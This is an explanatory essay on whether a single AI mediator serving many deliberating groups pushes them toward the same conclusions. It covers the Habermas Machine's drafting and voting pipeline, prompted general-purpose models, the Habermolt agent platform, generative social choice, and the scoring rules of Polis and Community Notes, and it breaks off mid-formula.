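# Does one AI mediator, used by many deliberating groups, steer them toward the same conclusions?

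## What it means for one AI mediator to steer many groups

An AI mediator is a computer system that takes the views of people who disagree and proposes or selects statements meant to express what they share. Human mediators have long done similar work in labour disputes, divorces and citizens' assemblies. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do part of this work by using what each member of a group has written to draft a text that most of them may be willing to sign. When one system serves many groups, they are all exposed to whatever tendencies it has in describing common ground. Researchers do not yet know how much this makes the groups' conclusions more alike.

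Suppose forty towns each bring together eight residents to discuss whether the country should charge drivers for every mile they drive. The residents first mark their support on a scale from 0 to 100. In every town, the same AI system then reads the residents' written opinions and drafts a group statement, a text meant to express their common ground. The residents criticise the draft, the system revises it, and everyone marks the scale again. Average support rises in thirty-four towns. An official reading the results would probably conclude that people come to favour the charge once they have thought about it, and may well be right. But the same system wrote all forty statements, and if it tends to describe common ground in terms that favour the charge, some of those towns moved for that reason.

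### Why organisers consult many groups

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, cites research finding that facilitated discussions work best with 6 to 12 people, and advice to use tables of 6 to 8 in deliberative processes. An assembly of 120 citizens would need 15 to 20 tables of that size, each with its own facilitator. Trained facilitators are scarce and cost money, which is a large part of the appeal of software that could do their job.

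Agreement between separate groups is also evidence for their conclusion. A single group of eight can go wrong if, for example, a fluent speaker dominates, nobody knows a crucial fact, or a bad local experience colours the discussion. These accidents differ from town to town, so if forty groups that never met reach the same conclusion, it is unlikely that accidents pushed them all in one direction. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they shared an influence, such as the same AI mediator, just as a detective trusts witnesses less on learning that they all read the same newspaper account first.

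Variety among the groups also protects against mistakes that any one of them would make. Residents of a remote village will notice how a charge per mile affects people without a bus service, which a group from a city centre may never consider. This protection works only if the village's statement includes the objection. An AI mediator that drops such objections in every group removes the protection from the whole process, while a careless human mediator in one town affects only that town's statement.

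### Convergence within a group and across groups

Convergence within a group means that its members end closer to each other than they began. Two neighbours who start at 20 and 80 on the scale and finish at 45 and 55 have converged in this sense, and most organisers want a mediator to bring that about. Convergence across groups means that the conclusions of separate groups end closer to each other or move in the same direction. Either can happen without the other. For example, every village could unite against the charge while every city unites in favour of it. So if an experiment finds that an AI mediator brought participants together, we can't conclude from that alone that it brought the groups together.

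Groups can also move in the same direction without ending closer together. If a town at 40 and a town at 60 both rise by 8 points, they finish at 48 and 68, still 20 points apart. A mediator that drew every group halfway towards 70 would move the same towns to 55 and 65, halving the gap. Either pattern would mislead someone who wants to know what the public thinks on average, and the second would also hide how much places differ.

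### Four causes of convergence across groups

**Groups may agree because they learn the same facts and hear the same good arguments.** If most participants did not know that revenue from fuel taxes falls as electric cars spread, and each group learns this, many groups may become more supportive of a charge per mile for the same sound reason. Advocates of deliberation hope for this kind of agreement, and nobody should want to remove it.

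**Drift in public opinion.** Groups may shift because everybody's views are shifting, for example if petrol prices jump between the first and last ratings. This is the easiest cause to check, because a survey of people who took no part would show the same shift.

Groups can lean the same way even without a mediator, because organisers usually give them all the same question, the same background material and often the same experts. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* recounts that Camden, a London borough, recently asked its residents what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care and support. This wording puts residents in the position of someone who receives care. Had the council asked how much it should spend on care, residents would have been answering as taxpayers, and groups across the borough might all have leaned the other way.

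An AI mediator may stress some arguments and omit others, soften one side's language more than the other's, or treat a compromise near some favoured position as the natural middle. Slant is a systematic difference between the position a mediator's text expresses and the position of the input it is meant to represent. A slanted draft need not change anyone's mind, since the group can reject it. Even a faithful summary of the opening opinions may shift people by showing them where the majority stands.

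In practice, the first and last causes are hard to separate. A good argument can spread without the mediator's help when people talk to one another directly, but when each person talks only to the mediator, it spreads only if the mediator passes it on.

### The mediator effect

The way out of this tangle is to ask what another mediator would have done. The mediator effect is the part of a change in groups' conclusions that would have been different with another mediator and the same participants, question and materials. An argument that any competent mediator would have passed on therefore does not count towards it, and an argument that only this one would have brought forward does. In symbols:

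change in group *g* on question *q* = *a*(*q*) + *b*(*m*, *q*) + *e*(*g*, *q*)

The term *a*(*q*) is the change common to all groups, whoever mediates, and it covers the first three causes. The term *b*(*m*, *q*) is the change due to mediator *m*, meaning the whole system of language model, operators' instructions, and rule for choosing among drafts. The term *e*(*g*, *q*) is the change due to chance events within group *g*, which largely cancel out over many groups.

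Suppose now that support in the forty towns rises by 8 points on average. At least three accounts fit.

| Account | *a*(*q*) | *b*(*m*, *q*) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mediator makes no difference | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The mediator does most of the work | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| The mediator holds the groups back | 12 | −4 | 8 |

The forty results fit every row equally well. Results from another four hundred towns with the same mediator would let us estimate the 8 more precisely, but not how it divides into *a* and *b*. The basic difficulty with a shared mediator (one system, or one underlying model, used by many separate groups) is that its influence looks just like a change the groups would have made anyway.

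Adding a second mediator lets organisers compare the effects of the two. Suppose they randomly assign twenty towns to mediator *m* and twenty to mediator *n*, and support rises by 8 points in the first twenty and by 2 in the others. Apart from chance, the 6-point difference comes from the mediators. Random assignment matters because towns that pick their own mediator may differ in other ways too. But the comparison shows only the difference between the two mediators' effects. Perhaps *m* raised support by 6 points, or perhaps *n* lowered it by 6. Groups that talk without a mediator can serve as a baseline, but people probably talk differently when nobody mediates, so the choice of baseline remains partly a convention.

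The formula also simplifies by treating the push as the same in every group. A mediator that sides with whichever view already has a majority would lower support in a sceptical town and raise it in a favourable one. These shifts might cancel out in the national average even if they were considerable in each town.

A mediator effect is not in itself a defect. Human facilitators have one too, although the OECD describes their role as guiding the process without providing content or directing the outcome. An AI that writes the group's statement does provide content. But forty human mediators have different temperaments, so their effects partly cancel out across groups. When forty groups share one mediator, the same effect recurs in all of them and looks like a conclusion they reached independently.

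### Some terms from machine learning and mediation

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose settings developers adjust, using text, until it predicts the next word well. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, estimates that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was trained on around 500 billion words. He adds that such models tend to amplify the most frequent patterns in their data. This is one reason to expect that a model's drafts for different groups will have something in common beyond what the groups told it.

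Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular job. Google DeepMind fine-tuned its model Chinchilla to write group statements, and the result, the Habermas Machine, is the best-known AI mediator. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate a text. Developers use it to train a language model towards outputs that people prefer, or to choose the best of several drafts. In both cases, the output reflects the tastes of the people who supplied the ratings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers can use it to compute a position score, a number for where a statement stands between "agree" and "disagree" on a question.

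In caucus mediation, a method taken from human practice, the mediator hears each party in private instead of presiding over an open debate. Members of a group then learn each other's views mainly, or only, through what the mediator writes. This gives the mediator more room to influence the group than it would have if the members talked directly.

### How far groups share mediators in practice

In the hypothetical case, separate groups discuss a common question, and one AI system drafts statements for them. Real projects combine some of these features. The broadest survey is the OECD study, written with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, which draws on desk research into 50 uses of AI in citizen participation from 22 countries. Thirty-two of the 50 were pilots or one-off efforts, and the OECD cautions that the findings do not generalise to all such uses. The foundation's shorter version,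 *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), gives the counts by type. Fifteen cases concern "sense-making" (sorting and summarising large numbers of contributions), nine concern chatbots that guide citizens through a process, and eight concern translation. The other six types, including facilitation, the closest to mediation, have at most four cases each. So in this uneven sample, AI systems that help small groups find common ground are still uncommon.

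Many deliberating groups already share the software that supports their discussions. According to the OECD, more than 250 cities and organisations use Consul, an open-source participation platform that began in Madrid. A city can run Consul without any AI, so sharing the platform does not mean sharing a mediator. But a consortium is developing AI tools for Consul, and if those tools come to include drafting or summarising, an ordinary software update could give many cities the same mediator. A Finnish national consultation of over 18,000 people, local consultations in five Finnish counties, and the public side of Austria's climate assembly have all used Polis, a platform that maps participants' votes on short statements. These processes covered different subjects, so their conclusions can't be compared directly.

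AI tools that summarise responses to many consultations are closer to the hypothetical case of one mediator serving many groups. The British government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and its AI unit is developing a tool called Consult to extract themes from the responses. The OECD reports that in a 2025 test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well and reduced reviewers' bias, but had trouble finding missing themes. If it consistently overlooks a certain kind of theme, it could affect hundreds of consultations, whereas an analyst's oversight would affect only one. *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), a blog post by MHCLG Digital, part of the British ministry responsible for local government, describes five English planning authorities, including Hull and Milton Keynes, that are trying out PlanAI on responses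 to their local plans. This is quite close to the hypothetical case, except that PlanAI summarises individual responses for planning officers and doesn't draft statements for a group to accept or reject. It therefore can't steer a discussion, but respondents also can't check its summary by voting on it.

The Waves trial in England involves actual deliberation. Demos, a cross-party think tank, leads it with €1 million, and Camden Council names Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, as the funder. More than 1,200 Camden residents answered the opening question about care, and 41 of them then met in three online sessions. Demos tested small discussions with a trained facilitator and others that participants largely ran themselves, while software nudged those who had not spoken. The organisers often reshuffled the tables and heard people bring ideas from earlier ones. This enlivened the talk,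 but it also means that agreement between tables is not independent evidence. The second council, South Staffordshire, is using Waves for a different question, the preparation of its local plan. The trial therefore offers no pair of groups from which to estimate a mediator effect. It could still matter later, because a further 25 councils will observe it so that they can use the tools themselves, according to *Waves*, a page from the British civic-technology charity mySociety.

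For "We the People", a conversation about freedom and equality in the United States, the Napolitan Institute (2025), a polling organisation, worked with Jigsaw, a technology incubator within Google. The institute recruited five people from every congressional district, over 2,400 in all, to spread the sample over the country. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* explains that participants voted on propositions which AI generated from everyone's conversations together. The project's pages describe one national conversation and no separate statement for each district. Unlike in the forty towns, then, any slant would affect a single national result, with no second group to compare it with. The Napolitan Institute reports that 94% of respondents felt represented in the conversation. This is encouraging, but it cannot rule out a slant, because people may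 feel represented by any of several different summaries.

None of these projects reproduces the forty towns in full. It is harder to establish how many of them share a mediator in the second sense, through a common underlying model. In its account of the Camden sessions, Demos names the platforms PSi and Zoom but no language model. Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute do not name one in their announcements either. The OECD's case descriptions identify the firms behind tools such as Insights, Echo and DeliberAIde but not the models, and its counts sort the 50 cases by task, not by model. Two councils that buy from rival firms may therefore be using the same model without knowing it. If their residents agreed, the councils would mistake this for agreement between two independent processes.

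## How a language model drafts a consensus statement, and where a slant can enter

If two councils unknowingly use the same model, whether they end up with similar statements depends on how the rest of their software uses it. The Habermas Machine is the best-documented example of such software, since its developers have published its design and training data. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

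About five people, all UK residents, consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the opinions average 65 words. The machine returns a few draft statements, which the members rate and rank without talking to one another. Each member then writes a critique of the top-ranked draft, the machine uses the critiques to write revised drafts, and the members rank again. Finally, they choose between the best first draft and the best revision. The whole process takes about 15 minutes.

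### How the machine picks a draft

Every draft that members see has already won an election in which no human voted. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable settings), writes 16 candidate statements from the members' opinions. A smaller version of Chinchilla, with 1.4 billion parameters, serves as the reward model. From one member's opinion and one candidate, it computes a score *s* for how much that member is likely to agree. The scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

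probability that the member prefers *A* to *B* = exp(*s*(*A*)) / (exp(*s*(*A*)) + exp(*s*(*B*)))

If two drafts have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the one the member prefers. A one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Ordering the 16 scores gives a predicted ranking for each member, and a voting rule combines these rankings to pick a winner. The machine repeats the whole procedure for each draft it shows members, so a group that ranks four drafts is choosing among four selected from 64 candidates.

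The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs. A statement that beats every other head to head wins outright, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) sets out, but sometimes there is no such statement. Suppose four people rank three statements in the order X, Y, Z, three people prefer Z, X, Y, and two prefer Y, Z, X. Then X beats Y by 7 to 2, Y beats Z by 6 to 3, and Z beats X by 5 to 4. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by comparing chains of victories, where a chain's strength is the smallest number of votes behind any victory in it. X wins because its chain to Z through Y has strength 6, against 5 for Z's direct win over X, and its direct win over Y has strength 7, against 5 for Y's only chain to X, which goes through Z.

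The method also handles near-duplicates, which a language model will probably produce if it answers the same request 16 times. Suppose three of five members favour a charge per mile and two oppose it, and the model writes three almost identical statements in favour and one against. If only first choices counted, each supporter might pick a different version, and the statement against would win with two votes. Head to head, however, every version in favour beats it by 3 to 2, so one of them wins. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) proves that the method has this property, known as independence of clones. A camp therefore doesn't lose because the model wrote its position several times, though a position the model never wrote still cannot win.

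To train the system, Tessler and colleagues collected data from 2,473 UK participants in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions. The researchers trained the reward model on participants' rankings of statements, and the generator largely on its own earlier output. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the online forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplementary materials, they fine-tuned the generator in three rounds on statements that it had written and that participants had rated above 5 out of 7 for quality.

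The researchers also ran ablations, which remove one component at a time to see how much it contributes. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election (the reward model together with the voting rule) did most to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. The ablations measured how much people liked the statements, not how slanted they were. The generator can still introduce a slant, because the election can only choose among the candidate statements the generator writes, and if they all lean the same way, the winning statement will too.

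### Entry points, stage by stage

Chinchilla also generated the questions. The researchers wrote 175 examples, used them to prompt the model for 10,000 more, and kept about 5,500 after vetting. A question like "should the National Health Service be privatised?" presents a choice for or against privatisation and leaves out intermediate positions, such as charging for missed appointments. Organisers who bring their own question avoid this problem in their own discussion, but the mediator they use was still trained to find common ground on questions that a model wrote.

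Chinchilla also started with any bias it had learned from its original training texts about which positions sound moderate. Fine-tuning it on its own best-rated statements could reinforce that bias, because a position that never appears in a draft can't be rated highly.

The raters all lived in Britain, and the researchers recruited most of them through an online crowdsourcing platform. If British raters tend to prefer statements that praise the National Health Service, the reward model may predict that an audience in Ohio would too. Tessler and colleagues see no reason to think that their findings depend on the British context, but say they don't know whether the findings would hold elsewhere. Even within Britain, the raters' tastes would favour the same kinds of statement in every group.

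Some of these preferences may have nothing to do with politics. Participants' rankings and ratings varied with the length of the statements, and the machine's statements averaged 126 words, compared with 105 for human mediators. A reward model trained on such rankings may favour longer statements. Longer statements have room for more reasons and provisos, and the language model has to supply any that aren't in the members' short opinions.

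The range of candidate statements may matter most. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the number of statements a group could adopt is enormous and often infinite. Sixteen drafts from one model cover very little of that range, and they may all be similar.

Errors in the reward model matter when they are systematic. The model's only information about each member is a short opinion and perhaps a critique. If it underestimates how strongly polite writers object, it will do so in every town, and statements they dislike will keep winning.

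The voting rule is a less likely source of slant. It favours statements near the middle of each group, and the middle differs from group to group, so it can increase agreement within each group without making the groups' conclusions more alike. The choice of rule still reflects values, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that designers could replace it with one that amplifies minorities. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Palomo Hernández's argument in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the machine's optimisation target, training data and aggregation method all encode a view of what deliberation is for.

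Finally, two statements can take the same position on a scale from "agree" to "disagree" and still influence readers differently. One might call a charge per mile a fair contribution to road upkeep, and the other a tax on getting to work. The compromises a model often proposes could spread in the same way. *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the draft the group ranked first mostly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways of raising turnout. No participant had suggested this investment. A good human mediator might have proposed it too. But if the model tends to offer this compromise whenever the subject comes up, forty groups could each adopt it as their own common ground.

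Members can counter a slant by ranking a slanted draft last, or by criticising it if it wins anyway. In the experiments they usually preferred the revised statement to the first one, so the critiques seem to have an effect. However, the same model writes the draft and the revision, and in the session on compulsory voting the revised drafts changed only minor details. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) raises a broader doubt about whether rankings can show that participants reasoned their way to common ground, since the model may instead have found a framing that was acceptable enough to everyone. The doubt is more serious when many groups share the model, because a framing that offends nobody in one town will probably offend nobody in the next.

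### What a free vote can and cannot correct

A small example shows how far voting protects a group. Suppose statements about the charge range from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour), and each member prefers the statement closest to their ideal point. The ideal points are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 in Group A, and 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7 in Group B. If the mediator offers statements at every whole number from 1 to 9, each group chooses its middle member's ideal point, which is 5 for A and 4 for B. If it offers only 6 to 9, both groups choose 6, because it is the first choice of three of the five members of A and four of the five members of B.

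| Candidates on offer | Group A chooses | Average distance from A's members | Group B chooses | Average distance from B's members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 5 | 2.0 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 6 to 9 | 6 | 2.2 | 6 | 2.2 |

Everyone voted freely, yet both groups moved towards the charge and the difference between them vanished. Perhaps more worrying, Group A is hardly less content with 6 than with 5 if dissatisfaction grows with distance from one's ideal point. Organisers who looked only at approval ratings would therefore have little reason to suspect a slant.

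Critiques can correct this if the model turns them into new candidates. Members at the low end would complain that 6 goes too far. If the revised candidates go as low as 4, A returns to 5 and B to 4. If they stop at 5, both groups choose 5, so an observer would still see them agree, even though only A has returned to its own choice.

An error in the reward model produces a different pattern. Suppose that the generator offers the full range, but the reward model places every member two points too high. The simulated elections then pick 7 for Group A and 6 for Group B, so both results shift but the gap between them stays the same. If members also see the neighbouring drafts (6, 7 and 8 in Group A, and 5, 6 and 7 in Group B), their votes bring the results back to 6 and 5. This corrects only half of the error, because members see no lower drafts they could vote for.

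### Mediators that prompt a general-purpose model

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and a council that wanted an AI mediator today would more likely buy one that gives written instructions to a general-purpose model. Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention this option for the Habermas Machine. When Tessler and colleagues tested how well a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted people's rankings, it did better than chance but clearly worse than their small, fine-tuned reward model. Google has since replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro several times, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

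Prompting a general-purpose model replaces the British raters and the machine-written training questions with the wording of the prompt and the preferences of whoever rated answers during that model's training. It also makes rival products more likely to share a model. If a product asks for only one consensus statement, there is no simulated election either.

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, show how much the wording of a prompt can matter. They had a model write consensus statements for ten deliberations under several prompts, and had two other language models rate how actionable the statements were from 1 to 5. One judge gave the statements 1.8 when the prompt asked for a position that the majority would actively endorse, and 3.9 when it asked for the most specific, concrete position that the majority supported. Specificity isn't a political slant, but a statement that names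 an institution and a deadline commits a group to more than a statement that praises transparency does. An operator could make that difference for every group at once by editing one clause of a shared prompt.

The study's main subject is Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and can then join discussions while the user is away. It writes an opinion, may propose a candidate statement, and ranks all the candidates. The Schulze method picks the winner. This design has no central author and no reward model trained on strangers' rankings, but a language model writes the participants' opinions for them before any mediation begins. At the time of the study, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations. The platform's own agents ran on one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

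Low and colleagues found that opinions agents wrote on their own were more alike than those written after the user was interviewed on the topic. They compared the embeddings of the opinions within each deliberation, using a similarity score that equals 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The score averaged 0.745 for opinions agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for those that followed an interview. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were no more varied, at 0.747. Low and colleagues take this as a sign that language models in general converge on such topics, in which case switching to another supplier would not help much. However, only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and people who complete one may differ from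 other users, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Shared instructions also affect how agents rank statements. Every agent's ranking prompt includes the instruction "Rank vague statements LOW", whatever its user thinks of vagueness. The opinion prompt forbids hedging, which may explain why users who corrected their agents often toned down a claim, for example from "essential" to "supporting". Corrections did not always succeed. When one user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union, the agent conceded this in the rewritten opinion but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. Only 8 of the 91 users whose platform-hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one, so the safeguard that voting and criticism provide in the Habermas Machine is largely missing here.

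A slant is also harder to measure when a model has written the mediator's input as well as its output. The two can then match perfectly while both misrepresent the participants. An auditor who ran the recorded opinions through a second mediator would not notice the slant, because it is already in the opinions.

### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that produces a slate of *k* statements for *n* participants, rather than one text the whole group must agree on. Each statement represents about *n*/*k* participants. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 who share a position have a claim to see it on the slate. The exact condition, balanced justified representation, requires assigning each participant to one statement, with nearly equal numbers per statement. A slate fails if *n*/*k* or more people would all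 rate some other statement at or above a certain level, and all rate their assigned statements below that level. The other statement can be any possible statement, whether or not anyone has written it.

The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time, each time finding the group of *n*/*k* people and the statement that together make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It adds that statement, sets those people aside and repeats with the rest. Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting slate meets the condition if the model can perfectly predict how any participant would rate any statement and can write the best statement for any given group. They also prove that if the number of people the model can take in at once falls even slightly short of *n*/*k*, no procedure can guarantee representation in every case. But random samples of participants are enough if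 participants' preferences have some structure, as real ones presumably do. A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025), gives each statement a cost and relaxes the condition to an approximate one. It warns against slates that give a view and its opposite equal space when far more people hold one of them.

No language model performs the two steps perfectly. Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose predictions of participants' ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it predicted their order correctly 86.7% of the time. In a pilot, the method condensed the views of 100 US residents on abortion into five statements. A fresh sample of 100 people rated the statements, and Fish and colleagues assigned 20 of them to each one. Of the 100, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently"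 or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 for five statements that GPT-4o wrote in a single step, so the more elaborate procedure brought a modest gain.

The researchers also looked for groups that the slate left out, by checking whether people would have preferred a statement from the single-step slate. The largest such group had 5 members, well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee. This is encouraging, but GPT-4o wrote both slates, so a position it rarely expresses would be missing from both, and the check would not detect the gap.

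A slate of statements removes the need to choose where the compromise should lie. In a process that spans many groups, that choice is where a slant could do the most damage. The villagers who have no bus service get their own statement if there are enough of them. A slant can still enter at the other points, and because one model summarises the answers, predicts the ratings and writes the statements, a single bias can affect all three steps. The prompt also requires the model to leave out anything that a member of the cluster fundamentally disagrees with. The people whose views went into the pilot never saw the statements, so they could not object to them.

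For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues propose to "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on statements written by other participants alongside the slate, and organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements revealed an overlooked group. A similar vote would help when a mediator writes a single statement. If the members of Groups A and B could put their own positions on the ballot next to the mediator's 6 to 9, A would again choose 5 and B 4, because the middle member's ideal point would be available. The remedy would be weaker in practice, since people also care how well a text is written and whether it acknowledges their concerns. By GPT-4o's own predictions, participants would prefer a generated statement to one by a random fellow participant about three times out of four. A slanted but well-written text could therefore still beat a fairer one that a participant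 wrote in five minutes.

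## How Polis and bridging-based ranking pick out shared views

Polis, which the Finnish and Austrian consultations used, mediates without writing anything. It collects short statements from participants, asks everyone to vote on them, and reports which ones opposing camps both support. But the software still selects which statements each person sees and which ones count as common ground, and it applies the same rules in every town that uses it.

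### From votes to clusters

If one of the forty towns used Polis to discuss the charge per mile, the organiser would post an open question and some opening statements. Residents would see one statement at a time, such as "people in villages have no alternative to driving", and click agree, disagree or pass. They could add their own statements but not reply to anyone else's.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software turns these votes into a map of opinion. It builds a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, and enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Most participants don't see every statement, so the software fills each gap with the average of other participants' votes on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.

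In a table with 100 columns, each participant's row is a point in a space with 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the two directions in which the points spread out most and flattens the space onto them, so that people who vote alike usually land close together. Someone who voted on only a few statements would land near the middle, because averages fill most of their row. Polis corrects for this by multiplying each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*Cp*), where *C* is the number of statements and *Cp* is the number they voted on. For a resident who voted on 25 of 100 statements, this doubles the distance.

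K-means clustering then sorts the points into *k* groups. It starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries every *k* from two to five and keeps the number that separates the groups most clearly. When almost 2,000 people took part in a Taiwanese consultation on Uber, Polis found two clusters, one that favoured ride-sharing apps and one that opposed them. The first direction on the map captured 22% of the variation in votes and the second 6.2%, so the map left out more than 70% of it.

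How much this matters depends on whether the missing variation is noise or real disagreement. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, points out that principal component analysis is not meant for two-valued data such as votes, and that k-means can put people in a cluster whose centre is far from them. Those people are then counted in a camp that votes quite differently from them. Grossi points to other clustering methods designed to represent participants fairly.

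### The group-informed consensus score

Once it has clusters, Polis computes a score for each statement:

group-informed consensus = product over all clusters of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Each factor estimates the probability that a member of that cluster agrees. The extra 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keep the first few votes from pushing it to an extreme. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does.

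Suppose Polis finds a cluster of 100 residents and another of 50, and everyone votes on each statement. Statement A has 90 supporters in the larger cluster and 10 in the smaller, so its score is 91/102 × 11/52, or about 0.19. Statement B has 65 and 33 supporters and scores 66/102 × 34/52, or about 0.42. B ranks higher although A has 100 supporters in total and B only 98. Because the score multiplies one factor per cluster, low support in any cluster lowers it, which Small and colleagues intend as a protection against the tyranny of the majority. The drawback is that 50 people can push down the ranking of a statement that nine-tenths of a group twice their size supports.

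The ranking also depends on where Polis draws the boundaries between clusters. The last column of the table gives the scores if Polis splits the larger cluster into two groups of 50, with each statement's supporters divided as shown in brackets.

| Statement | Agrees in the cluster of 100 | Agrees in the cluster of 50 | Score with two clusters | Score with three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (45 + 45) | 10 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
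| B | 65 (50 + 15) | 33 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| C | 60 (30 + 30) | 30 | 0.36 | 0.21 |

Statement C overtakes B without anyone changing a vote. This could happen in practice, because the number of clusters is not very stable. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) analysed the public records of 119 Polis conversations and recalculated the clusters from the final votes in 112 of them. The new number of clusters was the same as Polis had reported in 70 conversations, higher in 33 and lower in 9. Polis updates its map while votes are still arriving and starts each update from the previous result, so the outcome can depend on the order in which people voted. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated clusters are better, and compares only the number of clusters, not the resulting consensus scores.

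### The Community Notes model

Bridging-based ranking ranks items by approval from people who usually disagree, instead of by total approval. The Polis score does this with separate clusters of participants, while Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, uses a continuous scale. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X promises to display a note if enough contributors "from different points of view" find it helpful. A similar feature now runs on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Meta's *Community Notes* page.

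Nobody tells X what the raters' points of view are. Its algorithm infers them from past ratings, using a model that Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out as follows:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The term *μ* is the general level of ratings, and the rater intercept, *i*(rater), measures how generously a person rates. The factors *f* place raters and notes on a common scale, with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept, *i*(note), captures the approval that the other terms don't account for.

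An example shows why this leftover measures approval across camps. Let *μ* be 0.5, let all raters be equally generous, and put one camp at +1 on the scale and the other at −1. Ninety raters from the first camp call a note helpful, and ten from the second call it unhelpful. With a note factor of 0.5, the model predicts 1 (helpful) for the first camp and 0 (unhelpful) for the second, which matches every rating. The note intercept therefore stays at 0, even though 90% of raters approved. Now suppose both camps find a note helpful. A note factor can't account for this, because it would raise the prediction for one camp and lower it for the other, so the intercept has to rise to about 0.5 instead.

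If only the first camp has rated a note, a high intercept or a high factor would explain the ratings equally well. The model chooses between them by penalizing large values, and the penalty is five times heavier for intercepts (0.15) than for factors (0.03). In this example, the explanation with the lowest total penalty gives the note an intercept of only about 0.08 and a factor of about 0.42. In effect, the model treats approval from one side as partisan until raters from the other side have rated the note too.

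X displays notes with an intercept of at least 0.4, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), so only the note that both camps liked would appear. The full system adds other conditions, including a minimum of net helpful ratings and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5, according to Andreou and Sirivianos. Until 28 February 2022, X showed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Under that simpler rule, the note with 90% approval from a lopsided audience would have appeared.

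This model can be used for more than fact-checking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that applied it to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, with ratings of "agree" in place of "helpful". Forty towns could use it the same way.

### Where a common push can enter

A drafting model can influence a group through its choice of words. Polis doesn't draft statements, so it can't influence a group this way, but it also can't combine two partly popular statements into a better one. Its results depend on which statements people submit, who sees them and how the software scores them.

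Organisers supply the first statements. In the conversations that Gelauff studied, they wrote a median of 23 before voting began, and in the median conversation these made up 17.6% of all statements. If a ministry gave forty towns the same 23, every town would start from the ministry's view of what was at issue. This would be an effect of shared materials, not of the mediator, unless the software itself proposed the statements. However, participants disagreed more often when voting on opening statements (29.4% of votes) than on statements by other participants (17.0%).

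Organisers also decide which new statements to admit. Across 112 conversations, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, but a few very large conversations weigh heavily in this figure and the typical share was lower. Small and colleagues acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias. In Gelauff's data, the rejected statements that had already gathered votes stood out more for passes than for disagreement. This is somewhat reassuring, because it is what one would expect if organisers mostly removed unclear or irrelevant statements. But one organiser can moderate many conversations. DEMDIS, a Slovak organisation, ran 22 of the 119, so any habit of its moderators could have affected all 22.

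The order of the statements gives the software itself more influence. Polis draws the next statement for each participant at random, with odds proportional to a priority:

priority = [agree rate × (1 − pass rate) × (1 + extremity) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−votes/5))]²

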